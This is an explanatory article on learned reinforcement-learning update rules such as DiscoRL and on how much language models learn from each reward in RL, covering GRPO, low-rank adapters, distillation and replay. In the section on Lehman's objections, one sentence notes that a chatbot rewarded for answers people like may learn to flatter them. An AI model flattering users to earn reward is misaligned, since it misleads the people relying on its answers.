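DiscoRL's learning rule is a neural network, called the meta-network, with parameters η, whereas DQN's is a hand-written formula. The meta-network takes as input a short stretch of the agent's experience, including the actions, the rewards, the agent's own outputs at each step and a signal for the end of a rollout. Like LPG, it processes this experience backwards in time. It also has a second memory that persists across updates throughout the agent's training.

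For every step, the meta-network puts out a target policy π̂ and target lists ŷ and ẑ. The agent then changes its own parameters θ to reduce this loss:

L(θ) = E[ D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L_aux ]

As in LPG, D is the distance between an output and its target. L_aux is the part of the loss that trains q and p towards targets that people defined.

Suppose an agent on the centre square moves up or down with a probability of 0.5 each, and the meta-network sets targets of 0.2 for up and 0.8 for down. The distance is then

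D(π̂, π) = 0.2 × log(0.2 / 0.5) + 0.8 × log(0.8 / 0.5) ≈ 0.19

If an update raises the probability of a downward move to 0.6, the distance falls to about 0.09. The plain policy gradient would only have made the move the agent made more or less likely, depending on the return. The meta-network sets a target for every action at once, and can base the targets on the agent's predictions as well as its rewards.

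Like LPG's rule, the meta-network never receives the screen, so it can train agents with different observations, numbers of actions and network designs.

### An older RL algorithm in the outer loop

The meta-network starts with random parameters, so its first targets are useless. To improve it, Oh and colleagues trained many agents at once, each in its own environment and all with the same meta-network. The outer loop then estimated how a small change to η would have affected the agents' returns:

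∇J(η) ≈ E[ ∇_η θ × ∇_θ J(θ) ]

The term ∇_η θ measures how the agent's parameters would have differed under a slightly different rule, and ∇_θ J(θ) measures how its return depends on those parameters. Suppose θ and η are single numbers. If raising η by 0.01 would have raised θ by 0.05, and each unit of θ adds 2 to the return, then that change in η adds about 0.1 to the return. The outer loop averages such estimates over all the agents and changes η accordingly.

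The outer loop gets ∇_θ J(θ) from ordinary RL. It lets the updated agents play, then applies an actor–critic method, which is a policy gradient with a learned estimate of the return as its baseline. Methods of this type are decades older than DiscoRL, and hand-designed agents based on them score lower than Disco57. An older RL algorithm therefore helped to produce a stronger one. The argument from evolution depends on this step, which happened here on demanding games as well as in toy environments. However, the older algorithm worked inside a framework that people had designed, and it used far more experience than any one agent would.

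The outer loop traces the effects of each change to the rule through 20 of the agent's updates. As with LPG, tracing more updates takes more memory. DiscoRL's search reduced the memory needed by using a technique from *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025). The calculation involves second derivatives, because each update is based on a gradient. These derivatives form a symmetric matrix, so the computer can multiply in a different order and avoid storing many of the intermediate results. In a typical case this saved up to 95% of the working memory and 25% of the running time.

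Even so, 20 updates are a tiny part of an agent's training. *GREMLIN*, a small follow-up study (Gaspard, 2026), reports that each agent in the discovery process trained for 20, 50, 100 or 200 million steps before being replaced. Because the outer loop works on agents at different stages, it can detect what helps both early and late in training. But a change that slows an agent down at first and helps only after thousands of updates would appear harmful over only 20 updates.

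### Results on familiar and unfamiliar games

Disco57 had an interquartile mean human-normalised score of 13.86 on the 57 Atari games. This means a typical agent trained with it beat random play by almost 14 times as much as the human tester did. It also needed less running time than MuZero, a DeepMind agent that searches ahead in a learned model of the game.

The agents in this test started from scratch, but the rule had come from a search on the same 57 games. Researchers have also developed their own algorithms on Atari since 2013, which makes the comparison fairer. Tests on environments that were not part of the search are more important. For these, Oh and colleagues kept the rule fixed and used it to train new agents.

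| Benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, 57 games | 13.86 (in the search) | Similar score (in the search) |
| ProcGen, 16 games with randomly generated levels | Beat the published methods in the comparison (new) | Better than Disco57 (in the search) |
| Crafter, a survival game in a 2D world | Competitive with other methods (new) | Human level (new) |
| NetHack, a long and complex dungeon game | Third place on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition (new) | Better than Disco57 (new) |
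| Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes | Below Disco103 (new) | Close to MuZero, the best method (new) |

The ProcGen result is probably the strongest evidence that Disco57 doesn't just rely on tricks specific to Atari. ProcGen's levels vary, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route. In NetHack, Disco57 did well without hand-written subtasks or extra rewards for progress. The rule also worked for agents that had larger networks and trained for longer than those in the search, whereas the loss function evolved for the hopping robot in 2018 stopped working when agents trained for longer.

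All of these are games or game-like tasks with a fixed list of actions. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a researcher's summary of the study, notes that the results don't show the same advantage for robots, whose joints can move by any amount.

### What the rule discovered

Oh and colleagues studied what the lists y and z had come to represent. The values in these lists often spiked shortly before important events, such as a large reward. They also carried information about how undecided the policy would be a little later. They depended on different parts of the screen than the policy and the value estimates did.

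The rule uses these predictions to learn. When the researchers changed an agent's later predictions, the targets for its earlier ones changed too. DQN similarly uses the value of the next state to correct the value of the current one. The outer loop produced a rule that applies the same principle to quantities nobody had defined.

The researchers also repeated the search with parts of the method removed. The resulting rule was weaker without the learned predictions, y and z, so these were not just copies of the value estimates. It was also weaker without the value function, one of the oldest ideas in the field. The outer loop therefore added something useful to human knowledge about RL but still benefited from that knowledge.

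In another test, the search ran on simple grid worlds like those used to discover LPG, and the resulting rule did much worse on Atari. This suggests that LPG's modest results were partly due to its training tasks. Searching on grid worlds with a few rewarding squares does little to favor rules that can handle moving enemies, large networks and thousands of different screens.

### More games, better rules

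The search for Disco103 used ProcGen and the 30 three-dimensional tasks of DMLab-30 as well as the Atari games. Disco103 did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on the other benchmarks, including the three that neither search had used. Oh et al. conclude that discovery improves with the number, variety and complexity of the environments, and with the total amount of experience.

Comparing the two rules doesn't separate these causes. Disco57's search trained 128 agents on 1,024 Google TPUv3 cores for 64 hours. Disco103's search trained 206 agents on 2,048 cores for 60 hours, nearly twice as much computation. The extra computation may explain some of the improvement, although the poor results from grid worlds show that the choice of environments matters a great deal.

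If the trend continues, better rules could come from adding environments and computing power instead of new ideas about RL. But someone has to supply those environments, and Atari, ProcGen and DMLab-30 already include many of the standard ones. Two rules are also too few to show how quickly the benefits of adding more shrink.

### Still slow by human standards

Agents trained with the discovered rule still learn far more slowly than people. New agents trained for up to 200 million steps on each Atari game. If a step is one frame, as in the usual Atari allowance, this is 926 hours of play. If a step is an action that covers four frames, it is about five months of continuous play. Agents learn more from this experience with Disco57 than with earlier rules, so Disco57 is more sample-efficient at high levels of skill. Its Atari results are weak evidence of how well it performs in the first two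 hours of play, which Atari 100k measures.

The search did little to favor rules that learn quickly in those two hours, because 100,000 actions are only half a percent of even the shortest agent lifetime if a step is one action. A search with much shorter lifetimes might find a rule that learns faster at the start and perhaps stops improving sooner.

A more basic limit is that every new agent starts with random parameters, and the learning rule can't supply the prior knowledge that people bring to a new game. A better rule can help an agent learn this knowledge from fewer examples, but the agent still has to learn to interpret images from scratch in every game.

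The search found the best version of Disco57 after about 600 million steps per game, or 34.2 billion in total. If Disco57 needed half of an older algorithm's 200 million steps per game, it would have to learn 342 new games to save as many steps as the search used. Even a rule that needed no experience would have to be applied to 171 games.

Oh and colleagues instead compare the search with human research. Their 600 million steps per game equal three ordinary experiments, and a team that develops an algorithm by hand may well run more than that. This is a reasonable argument for using such searches, but the figure covers only the successful search, not the experiments that went into designing the meta-network, the outputs and the outer loop. If researchers can reuse the design, later searches will need less of this work, so the comparison may become more favourable.

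### Lehman's objections

Joel Lehman, the AI researcher whose example of breeding intelligent bacteria Clune had borrowed, wrote a commentary on the study for *Nature*. He was impressed that the rule worked on new tasks, but did not think it meant that AI was about to start improving itself without human guidance. Oh and colleagues had not claimed that it did.

Lehman's first objection is that people designed the space of possible rules. Lehman considers that design the study's main conceptual advance. The space has to be large enough to contain new algorithms, but small and smooth enough for the outer loop to find them. It therefore excludes radically different ideas about RL, and people would need new insights to include them. For example, every rule in DiscoRL's space works by setting targets for a policy and some predictions. The outer loop can't find a rule that makes an agent plan ahead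 in a world model or choose its own practice tasks.

The experiments that removed parts support this objection. The search did worse without the value function or the lists y and z, and it could not add them itself. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* lists other parts that people designed, including the agent's architecture, the form of the loss and the procedure for improving the rule. Byrnes made much the same criticism of earlier searches, but it applies less strongly here. The search that rediscovered temporal-difference learning chose a short formula, while this one set all the parameters of a neural network. The result contained predictions that its designers had not thought of.

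The second objection is to the search method. Lehman doubts that the meta-gradient can lead to endless innovation, because it makes one small improvement after another, without insight and without exploring very different ideas. Small steps can add up to something new, as the learned predictions show. However, the outer loop can't easily reach a better rule if every path to it passes through worse ones. The 20-update window makes this more of a problem, because some useful changes would look worse until they had more updates to take effect.

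Lehman also notes that some of the hardest problems in RL lie outside the learning rule. A rule that maximises reward efficiently doesn't help choose the right reward. If people reward a chatbot for answers they like, it may learn to flatter them, and a stronger rule could make it learn this faster. As alternatives to the meta-gradient, Lehman suggests evolutionary searches and language models that write new algorithms as code.

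### Random games as a training set

Google DeepMind's public code release, *DiscoRL* (2025), contains the parameters of Disco103 and the software for running new searches. Other researchers have since used it to test Disco103 and to attempt smaller searches, but none of their studies repeats the original search at full scale.

In *GREMLIN* (November 2026), the independent researcher Gaspard used the method to address the shortage of environments, replacing human-designed games with random neural networks. Each game's state is a list of 32 numbers, and a network with random parameters calculates how each of four actions changes it. Half of the reward depends on whether the agent follows a hidden random strategy, and the other half comes from a random network that scores the next state. These games take almost no effort to produce, but many are useless for training. Gaspard kept only games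 in which a standard agent learned to beat simple habits, such as always taking the same action, and then chose 16 of them.

The search took 616 hours of GPU time and 224.8 million steps, about 150 times fewer steps than Disco57's. About a fifth of the steps went into measuring the agents' performance so that the outer loop could improve the rule. Gaspard then used the rule to train new agents on the 16 games, on four random games that the search had not used, and on six games that people had designed. The new agents did better on all 26 games than agents trained with the initial, random rule.

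The table shows average returns on the human-designed games after four million actions; higher is better. In the four Atari games, the agents received the contents of the console's memory instead of the screen.

| Game | Random initial rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
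| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Some of what GREMLIN's rule had learned clearly carried over to games unlike those it was trained on, but DQN beat it on all six games. It was also slower: on four of the random games, it needed four million actions to get about as close to DQN's final level as DQN got in 500,000. These results come from a single search, and they varied a lot. In Space Invaders, three of the five agents came close to DQN's average, and the other two did worse than agents with the random rule.

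The scores for Disco103 are more surprising, since DQN beat it on four of the six games. They don't contradict the *Nature* results, because Gaspard's agents had small networks, trained for far fewer steps and received a different kind of input. A different learning rate might also have suited Disco103 better. But the scores do suggest that the rule's advantage depends on conditions similar to those in which it was discovered. DQN, which dates from 2013, may be a better choice for someone who needs a small agent to learn a simple task quickly.

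### Testing the released rule

Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, examined Disco103 on small tasks to find out what its long-term memory does. In one test, Luo multiplied the rewards an agent gets for catching a falling object by various factors. With its memory intact, the rule worked well with rewards from a thousandth to a thousand times their normal size. When Luo erased the memory after every update, the rule failed with rewards much smaller than normal. The memory therefore seems to help the rule adjust to the scale of the rewards, which engineers often have to do by hand.

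Luo also reversed the controls partway through training. Disco103 led DQN by a wide margin, 0.516, on a summary measure of performance after the switch, but the lead came from how much outdated experience each agent kept in its replay buffer, not from a better way of adapting. The two buffers were different sizes. DQN led by 0.090 when Luo made the sizes equal, and by 0.315 when Luo emptied the buffers at the switch.

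Disco103 doesn't seem to have solved exploration either. Luo tested it on the grid in which a diver must go right at every step to reach the chest. On a grid of size 12, Disco103 found the reward within 12,000 rollouts in 11 of 15 runs, while a standard actor–critic agent found it in all 15. Random play needs 4,096 rollouts on average, so it should find the reward within 12,000 in about 95% of runs. There were few runs, but there is no sign that the rule explores better than chance.

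In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) used Disco103, which was discovered using only single agents, to train agents that work with a partner. In a short navigation task, the pair's score rose by 1.07, but the Disco103 agent did slightly worse than before training when paired again with the untrained version of its partner. Most of the improvement had come from the partner, or from habits that worked only for that pair. With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO, a hand-designed algorithm for groups of agents. In the cooking game Overcooked, Disco103's agents scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 2.99 for MAPPO's, which had learned rigid routines and often collided with their new partners.

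Luo and Li also trained the rule itself further on tasks with partners. One version improved the return in Overcooked by about 1.4 when the partner followed a fixed script. This is a step towards improving a discovered rule in further rounds, but people still ran the outer loop with a method they had chosen. The result doesn't show that a discovered rule can make the search for its successor more efficient.

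Two of the *Nature* paper's authors, David Silver and Junhyuk Oh, have left DeepMind. Silver founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to reach superintelligence through RL. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that Oh has joined to lead its RL work, and that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation.

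## 2025 and 2026: how much language models learn from each reward

Unlike an agent trained with DiscoRL's rule, a language model starts RL with extensive knowledge from pretraining, during which it learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. Developers then use RL to make it better at solving problems, which produced "reasoning models" such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. RL adds information to a network very slowly, however, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

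### Several attempts at one problem

Most of this training is RL with verifiable rewards, meaning a program can check the answers. The model writes its reasoning and a final answer, and the program compares the answer with the correct one or runs the model's code on tests. The reward is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each token the model writes is an action, so a rollout can contain tens of thousands of actions.

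Many policy-gradient algorithms estimate their baseline with a second network, which is expensive when the networks are this large. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the standard algorithm for language models, has the model attempt each problem several times and uses the average reward of the group instead. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give the weight of rollout i in a group of G:

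Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / (std(r₁, …, r_G) + ε)

Here r is a rollout's reward, std measures how much the rewards in the group vary (their standard deviation), and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the model attempts a problem four times and only the third attempt is right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the third attempt gets a weight of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. The update makes every token of the correct attempt more likely, including any detours, and every token of the wrong ones less likely, including any sensible steps. The rarer result always gets the weight of larger magnitude, so if three attempts had been right, the one failure would have had a weight of −1.73.

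If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* notes that GRPO typically needs eight or more attempts per problem, and Khatri and colleagues mostly used 16. Even with 16, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail every attempt in 85% of groups.

### At most one bit per rollout

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information, however long the rollout. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), by the University of Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, compares this with pretraining. The paper was published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Picking out one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, or about 11 if the model has already learned how common each token is. For most of pretraining, the model can also predict the next token from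 the preceding text, so the token provides only about 3 bits. As a rough check, Ord divided GPT-4's estimated storage capacity by its estimated number of training tokens and also got about 3 bits per token.

In RL, the model might write 10,000 tokens before it receives one bit of information, or 0.0001 bits per token, which is 30,000 times less than in pretraining. Ord guesses that a rollout could exceed a million tokens for programming tasks that take a person an hour or two, which makes the ratio about three million. Overall, Ord estimates that moving from pretraining to RL reduces the information available from the same amount of computation by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

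Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host who writes about AI, pointed out that even one bit is optimistic, because a reward provides that much only when the model's success rate is 50%. The table compares how much a model learns from being told whether its one-token answer was right with how much it learns from seeing the correct answer, as it does in pretraining.

| Chance of a correct answer | Bits from a pass or fail | Bits from seeing the answer |
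|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00018 | 16.6 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.15 |

RL has the advantage when the success rate is above 50%, but Patel argues that this range covers only a small part of training. In pretraining, each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes roughly as much computation as the one before. Going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 would therefore take four stages of roughly equal computation, and each reward would carry less than a tenth of a bit throughout the first three. Updates are also erratic at low success rates, because most batches contain no successes and an occasional batch contains a single success with a huge weight.

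Several attempts at the same problem don't fully make up for this. If a problem has one correct answer and four attempts give four different answers, there are only five possible results, because either one of the four is right or none is. The rewards therefore give at most 2.3 bits about the answer, and less if some of the attempts agree. Changing billions of parameters in each update doesn't help either. The model's own text determines the direction in which each parameter moves, and the rewards determine only how far it moves and whether it goes forwards or backwards.

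Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits, and that a network may not absorb all the information available in either kind of training. Ord also notes that much of the information in pretraining has little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Developers can raise the limit for RL by giving partial credit, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a graded score. Ord's best guess is that the shortage of information reduces the breadth of a model's abilities more than their depth. RL can make a model excellent at the tasks it practises, but without the unplanned improvements in thousands of other areas that came with more pretraining.

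### Large gains from few updates

In July 2026, the AI researcher Beren Millidge pointed out that RL on language models is often very fast. He had at first accepted the argument that it should be slow because each rollout provides so little information. A model can improve noticeably within ten updates, whereas ten updates of pretraining achieve almost nothing. It can go from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred to a few thousand updates.

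Even the longer training runs provide little information by this measure. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through RL without first imitating worked solutions, trained for 10,400 updates on 32 problems each, with 16 attempts per problem. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, calculates that these 5.3 million attempts provided about 5.3 million bits, counting one bit per attempt. That is two-thirds of a megabyte, less than the size of many photo files.

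Millidge's explanation is that these few bits concern the goal itself. In pretraining, a model has to predict every token, even though most tokens in a solution have little to do with whether it works. The reward in RL depends only on whether the solution works. Pretraining has also already supplied language, facts and basic skills, so RL only has to change the model a little. On Atari, agents had to learn everything from rewards, so much the same kind of algorithm needed weeks of play.

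In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) describe how reinforcement learning might separate the useful features of a solution from the irrelevant ones. Features that help a solution succeed tend to occur together with rewards, while irrelevant ones cancel out over many rollouts, as in the chain of 20 choices where only the first one counted. A model that imitates a written solution can't tell which features matter, so it has to learn all of them.

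If this is right, RL should work only on tasks the model can already do sometimes. Millidge accepts this part of Patel's argument and says it explains why developers have come to rely on "mid-training", a stage between pretraining and RL in which the model learns to predict text that resembles the target tasks. It should also be possible to store what RL adds in a very small change to the network.

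### How small can the change be?

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way to train a network while leaving its original parameters alone. A layer of the network multiplies its input by a large matrix W, and LoRA adds a correction made from two thin matrices:

W′ = W + γBA

The number γ scales the correction. At rank 1, the smallest setting, B has one column and A has one row, so training adjusts 8,000 numbers for a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix instead of 16 million.

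Thinking Machines found that training only a rank-1 adapter by RL taught models mathematics as well as training every parameter did. In one experiment, a model with eight billion parameters made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, which could provide at most 320,000 bits. Its rank-1 adapter had three million parameters, more than enough to store that much information. Small adapters did worse than full training when the models learned from large collections of written examples, as one would expect if those examples contained more information than the adapters could hold.

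But three million parameters can store far more than 320,000 bits, so this is a loose test. Morris and colleagues ran a much tighter one, training only a handful of numbers that set the strengths of fixed random mixtures of patterns already present in the model's matrices. With 13 of these numbers, which take up 26 bytes, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 76% to 91%. Imitating written solutions with the same 13 numbers raised it only to 83%. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and imitation reached 84%.

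The next table shows the same model after RL on harder problems. The last column includes four further tests.

| Parameters trained | GSM8K (%) | MATH500 (%) | Average of six tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 53.2 |
| 100,352 | 92.8 | 78.0 | 54.6 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 55.2 |

Training only thirteen parameters produced two-thirds of the average improvement from training the whole network. Those parameters hold 208 bits, about a thousandth of the information that the roughly 205,000 rollouts could have provided. A method for solving competition problems would not fit in 208 bits, so nearly all of it must have been in the model already. This strongly supports the part of Millidge's explanation about pretraining.

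The comparison with imitation is weaker evidence. The written solutions were not in the model's own style, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the result might change if the model imitated its own output. The improvement on GSM8K is also hard to interpret, because the untrained model scores 76% in one experiment and 88.2% in the table, which takes its baseline from another study. Some of the gain may therefore come from details such as the format of the answers. Qwen's pretraining data may also have included similar problems, and Llama models needed more parameters to reach the same results.

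These experiments also show why bits are a poor measure of capability. Advice to check every step before answering takes perhaps a hundred bits to write down and could improve answers to thousands of problems, while a telephone directory takes millions of bits and improves hardly any. In a forum discussion of Ord's work, one commenter guessed that about a millionth of the information in OpenAI's o3 came from RL, although o3 was much more than a millionth better than its predecessor GPT-4o. Ord's limit still matters when a task requires a model to learn many new things, and Millidge agrees that RL could not teach a network language from scratch.

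### How the gains grow with computation

A few updates that use little compute can help a great deal, but developers also want to know what happens when they use much more. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated this from OpenAI's published charts of its models' scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students. The charts compare RL with inference, the computation a model uses to answer a question, which depends mainly on how many tokens it writes.

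o1's score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference computation, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more RL computation. Each tenfold increase in RL therefore added about half as many percentage points as a tenfold increase in inference, so matching the effect of 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more RL. A later chart covering o1 and o3 fits this estimate, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% as RL computation increased 10,000-fold.

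Ord then compared RL with pretraining. Each GPT model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining computation than the one before. Earlier studies had estimated that getting the same benefit from inference would take about 1,000 times more inference computation. RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, so it would take about 1,000,000 times more RL computation.

Increasing RL was inexpensive at first because models were trained with so little of it. If o1's RL added 1% to the cost of its pretraining and o3's added 10%, a tenfold increase in RL raised the total cost by less than a tenth. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL makes the total 5.5 times larger. The AI company xAI suggested in July 2025 that its Grok 4 had reached this point. Ord concluded in November 2025 that inexpensive growth in RL would end after RL had grown by another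 factor of 10 or 100.

The calculation relies on a few charts from one company, mostly for one type of problem. Another commenter found a gap in the theory behind it. Ord had linked RL's poor growth to the shortage of information, but if RL always needed 10,000 times more computation than pretraining, each further tenfold increase in computation would still help as much as before. RL would fall further behind only if its efficiency declined as training went on.

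Ord accepted this, and suggested that longer rollouts could be part of the reason. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 during training. If the length of a rollout grows in proportion to the number of updates n, total computation C grows with n², so

n ∝ √C, and log n = ½ log C

A hundred times more computation then allows only ten times more updates. This would halve the benefit of each tenfold increase in computation, which would explain a large part of the effect Ord had found. The commenter added that models may have overfitted to small sets of problems, which developers can correct by creating more problems. The commenter guessed that matching 100 times more pretraining would take between 1,000 and 10,000 times more RL, rather than 1,000,000.

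Khatri and colleagues measured the growth directly, in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). They describe the share of problems a model solves after an amount of RL computation C by an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the score before RL, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, the model has made 80% of the gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid, so even a large increase in computation after that adds little.

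Most changes to the training method affected how fast a model approached its ceiling, and a few changed the ceiling. Calculating the last layer with higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches and longer rollouts also raised it but slowed progress at first, so a method that does worse in a short experiment can do better in a long one. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. They dropped problems on which every attempt in a group had the same result, and stopped using problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time.

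They then trained a model with eight billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours, and its final score was close to the one they had predicted from the first 50,000. A much larger model overtook it with a sixth of the RL computation and had a higher estimated ceiling. This fits Millidge's view that RL builds on what the model learned in pretraining. It also means that the ceiling depends on the model, the method and the set of problems.

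A straight line like Ord's can still describe the middle of such a curve well. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that both shapes fitted its results almost perfectly, because the levelling-off appears only late in training. In mathematics, predictions were reliable up to about twice the computation already used, but they were less reliable in programming and planning. ScaleRL's main prediction also extended only twofold. These results are not a sound basis for predicting the effect of a 1,000,000-fold increase with either curve.

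### Asking a teacher about every token

If each rollout takes a lot of compute and provides at most one bit, it makes sense to look for ways to get more information from it. In on-policy distillation, a student model attempts a problem and a stronger teacher model assesses every token the student wrote. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares ordinary RL to learning chess from wins and losses alone, and distillation to having a coach grade each move.

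The teacher doesn't write anything. It calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token itself, and the student's reward for the token is

log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5, the reward is −2.3 when the teacher gives it 0.05 and 0.47 when the teacher gives it 0.8. In one example, a student model calculated how many ice cubes would be left in a frying pan without accounting for melting. The tokens that began the mistaken reasoning received large penalties. The wrong answer at the end received almost no penalty, because it followed from what the student had already written.

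To measure the advantage, Thinking Machines trained a model by RL for 70 updates. They then used that model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original, which reached the same level in fewer than ten updates. Since distillation also worked with shorter rollouts and smaller batches, it needed 50 to 100 times less computation. The Qwen3 Technical Report includes a similar comparison on AIME. RL took 17,920 GPU-hours and reached 67.6%, while on-policy distillation took 1,800 GPU-hours and reached 74.4%.

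These savings apply to copying a skill from a teacher model, which someone has to train first. Thinking Machines suggests that most of the computation in RL goes into searching for a good strategy, which distillation can skip because the student only has to learn the final one. A slow search could therefore be worthwhile if many models learn from its result, as with the learned update rules, though here the models acquire a skill instead of a way of learning. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* found that distillation works only if the teacher and student reason in compatible ways and the teacher can do something the student has not already learned, so choosing a teacher with a higher test score is not enough.

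### Using a rollout more than once

Unlike DQN, reinforcement learning on language models usually uses each rollout only once. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that this is simple and avoids the difficulties of learning from an older policy's output. It is also wasteful, since generating rollouts can take more than 80% of the computation.

*Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* tested a replay buffer for language models. Some GPUs keep adding new rollouts to the buffer while others train on random samples from it. *RL Experience Replay* (2026), a technical summary of the study, explains how this saves compute. If the training part of an update takes 1 unit of compute and generating its rollouts takes μ units, an update without replay takes 1 + μ. With replay it takes 1 + W/T, where W is the number of GPUs that generate rollouts and T is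 the number that train. If six GPUs generate and two train, an update takes 4 units. Moving one GPU from generation to training reduces this to 2.67.

The drawback is that old rollouts come from an outdated policy, and repeated use makes the training data less varied. For a given limit on their age, the study derives the best amount of reuse:

y = √( μ / (ρ + 1/x) )

Here y is the number of rollouts used for training per new one generated, x measures how old the rollouts in the buffer can be, and ρ measures how strongly they are correlated. If generation takes four times as much computation, the best amount of reuse doubles. In tests on mathematics with a seven-billion-parameter model, replay reduced the computation for generating rollouts by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. The model learned slightly less from each update, but training was more stable and its answers stayed more varied.

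This is a problem for another part of Millidge's explanation, his claim that pretraining leaves language models so finely tuned that outdated rollouts can easily damage them, whereas Atari agents can learn from almost anything. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) also found that simple replay can destabilise training, because a language model's policy changes quickly. But they avoided the instability by deleting old rollouts, including new ones in every batch, and favouring those with large positive or negative weights. Their method did better than ordinary GRPO on models of three sizes.

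*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) went much further, training a model only on rollouts it had generated before training began, eight for each problem. These rollouts provided 157 updates with large batches and 1,259 with small ones. The average score on five mathematics tests was 41.9% with large batches and 44.2% with small ones, even though the small-batch rollouts were far more out of date by the end. The batch size and the number of updates changed together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the rollouts' age. But it shows that, given a suitable method, a language model can keep learning from old rollouts for much longer than Millidge's account suggests.

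Another method reuses the problems but generates new answers. *Prompt replay* (2026) keeps a store of problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, since these provide the most information. The model improved faster at first, but ordinary training eventually caught up. Engineers are also building replay into training software. *ReFlow* (2026), for instance, sends each answer to the replay buffer as soon as it is complete, so fewer GPUs are idle while the longest answers finish.

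### Learning from an explanation of the failure

People rarely learn from a single bit. Patel points out that an entrepreneur whose company has failed learns mostly from what happened along the way. A language model's rollout also contains much more information than its reward, such as error messages and the point where an argument went wrong, but GRPO uses none of this information to determine what to change.

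*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) describes Fast-Slow Training, which trains the model's parameters by RL in the usual way and also keeps a small collection of written instructions that the model reads before each problem. Every six updates, a second language model reads some rollouts, criticizes them and proposes better instructions. The most successful instructions go into the next round. The instructions can change after a handful of rollouts, while the parameters change slowly. RL² also learned at two speeds, but its fast learner emerged from training, whereas people designed the one in Fast-Slow Training.

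On three types of task, the method reached the best score of ordinary RL in fewer updates, and its estimated ceilings were higher.

| Task | Reduction in updates | Ceiling with RL alone | Ceiling with Fast-Slow Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting what a program will output | 3.0 times | 43.0% | 47.4% |
| Mathematics | 1.4 times | 46.4% | 49.2% |
| Checking claims against several sources | 3.0 times | 17.3% | 25.0% |

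Rewriting the instructions takes extra rollouts and calls to the second model, so the saving in total computation may be smaller. The new instructions helped much more on some tasks than on others. In checking claims, the model solved 11.6% of problems with only the trained parameters, 10.6% with only the new instructions, and 21.2% with both. In mathematics, nearly all of the gain came from the parameters.

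Fast-Slow Training's advantage was clearest when the model had almost no successes to learn from. In a puzzle about finding a path through a network of points, ordinary RL earned almost no reward for about 250 updates. Fast-Slow Training began to earn rewards after about 50, because the feedback identified where each path had failed. Once better instructions had produced a few successes, RL could reinforce them.

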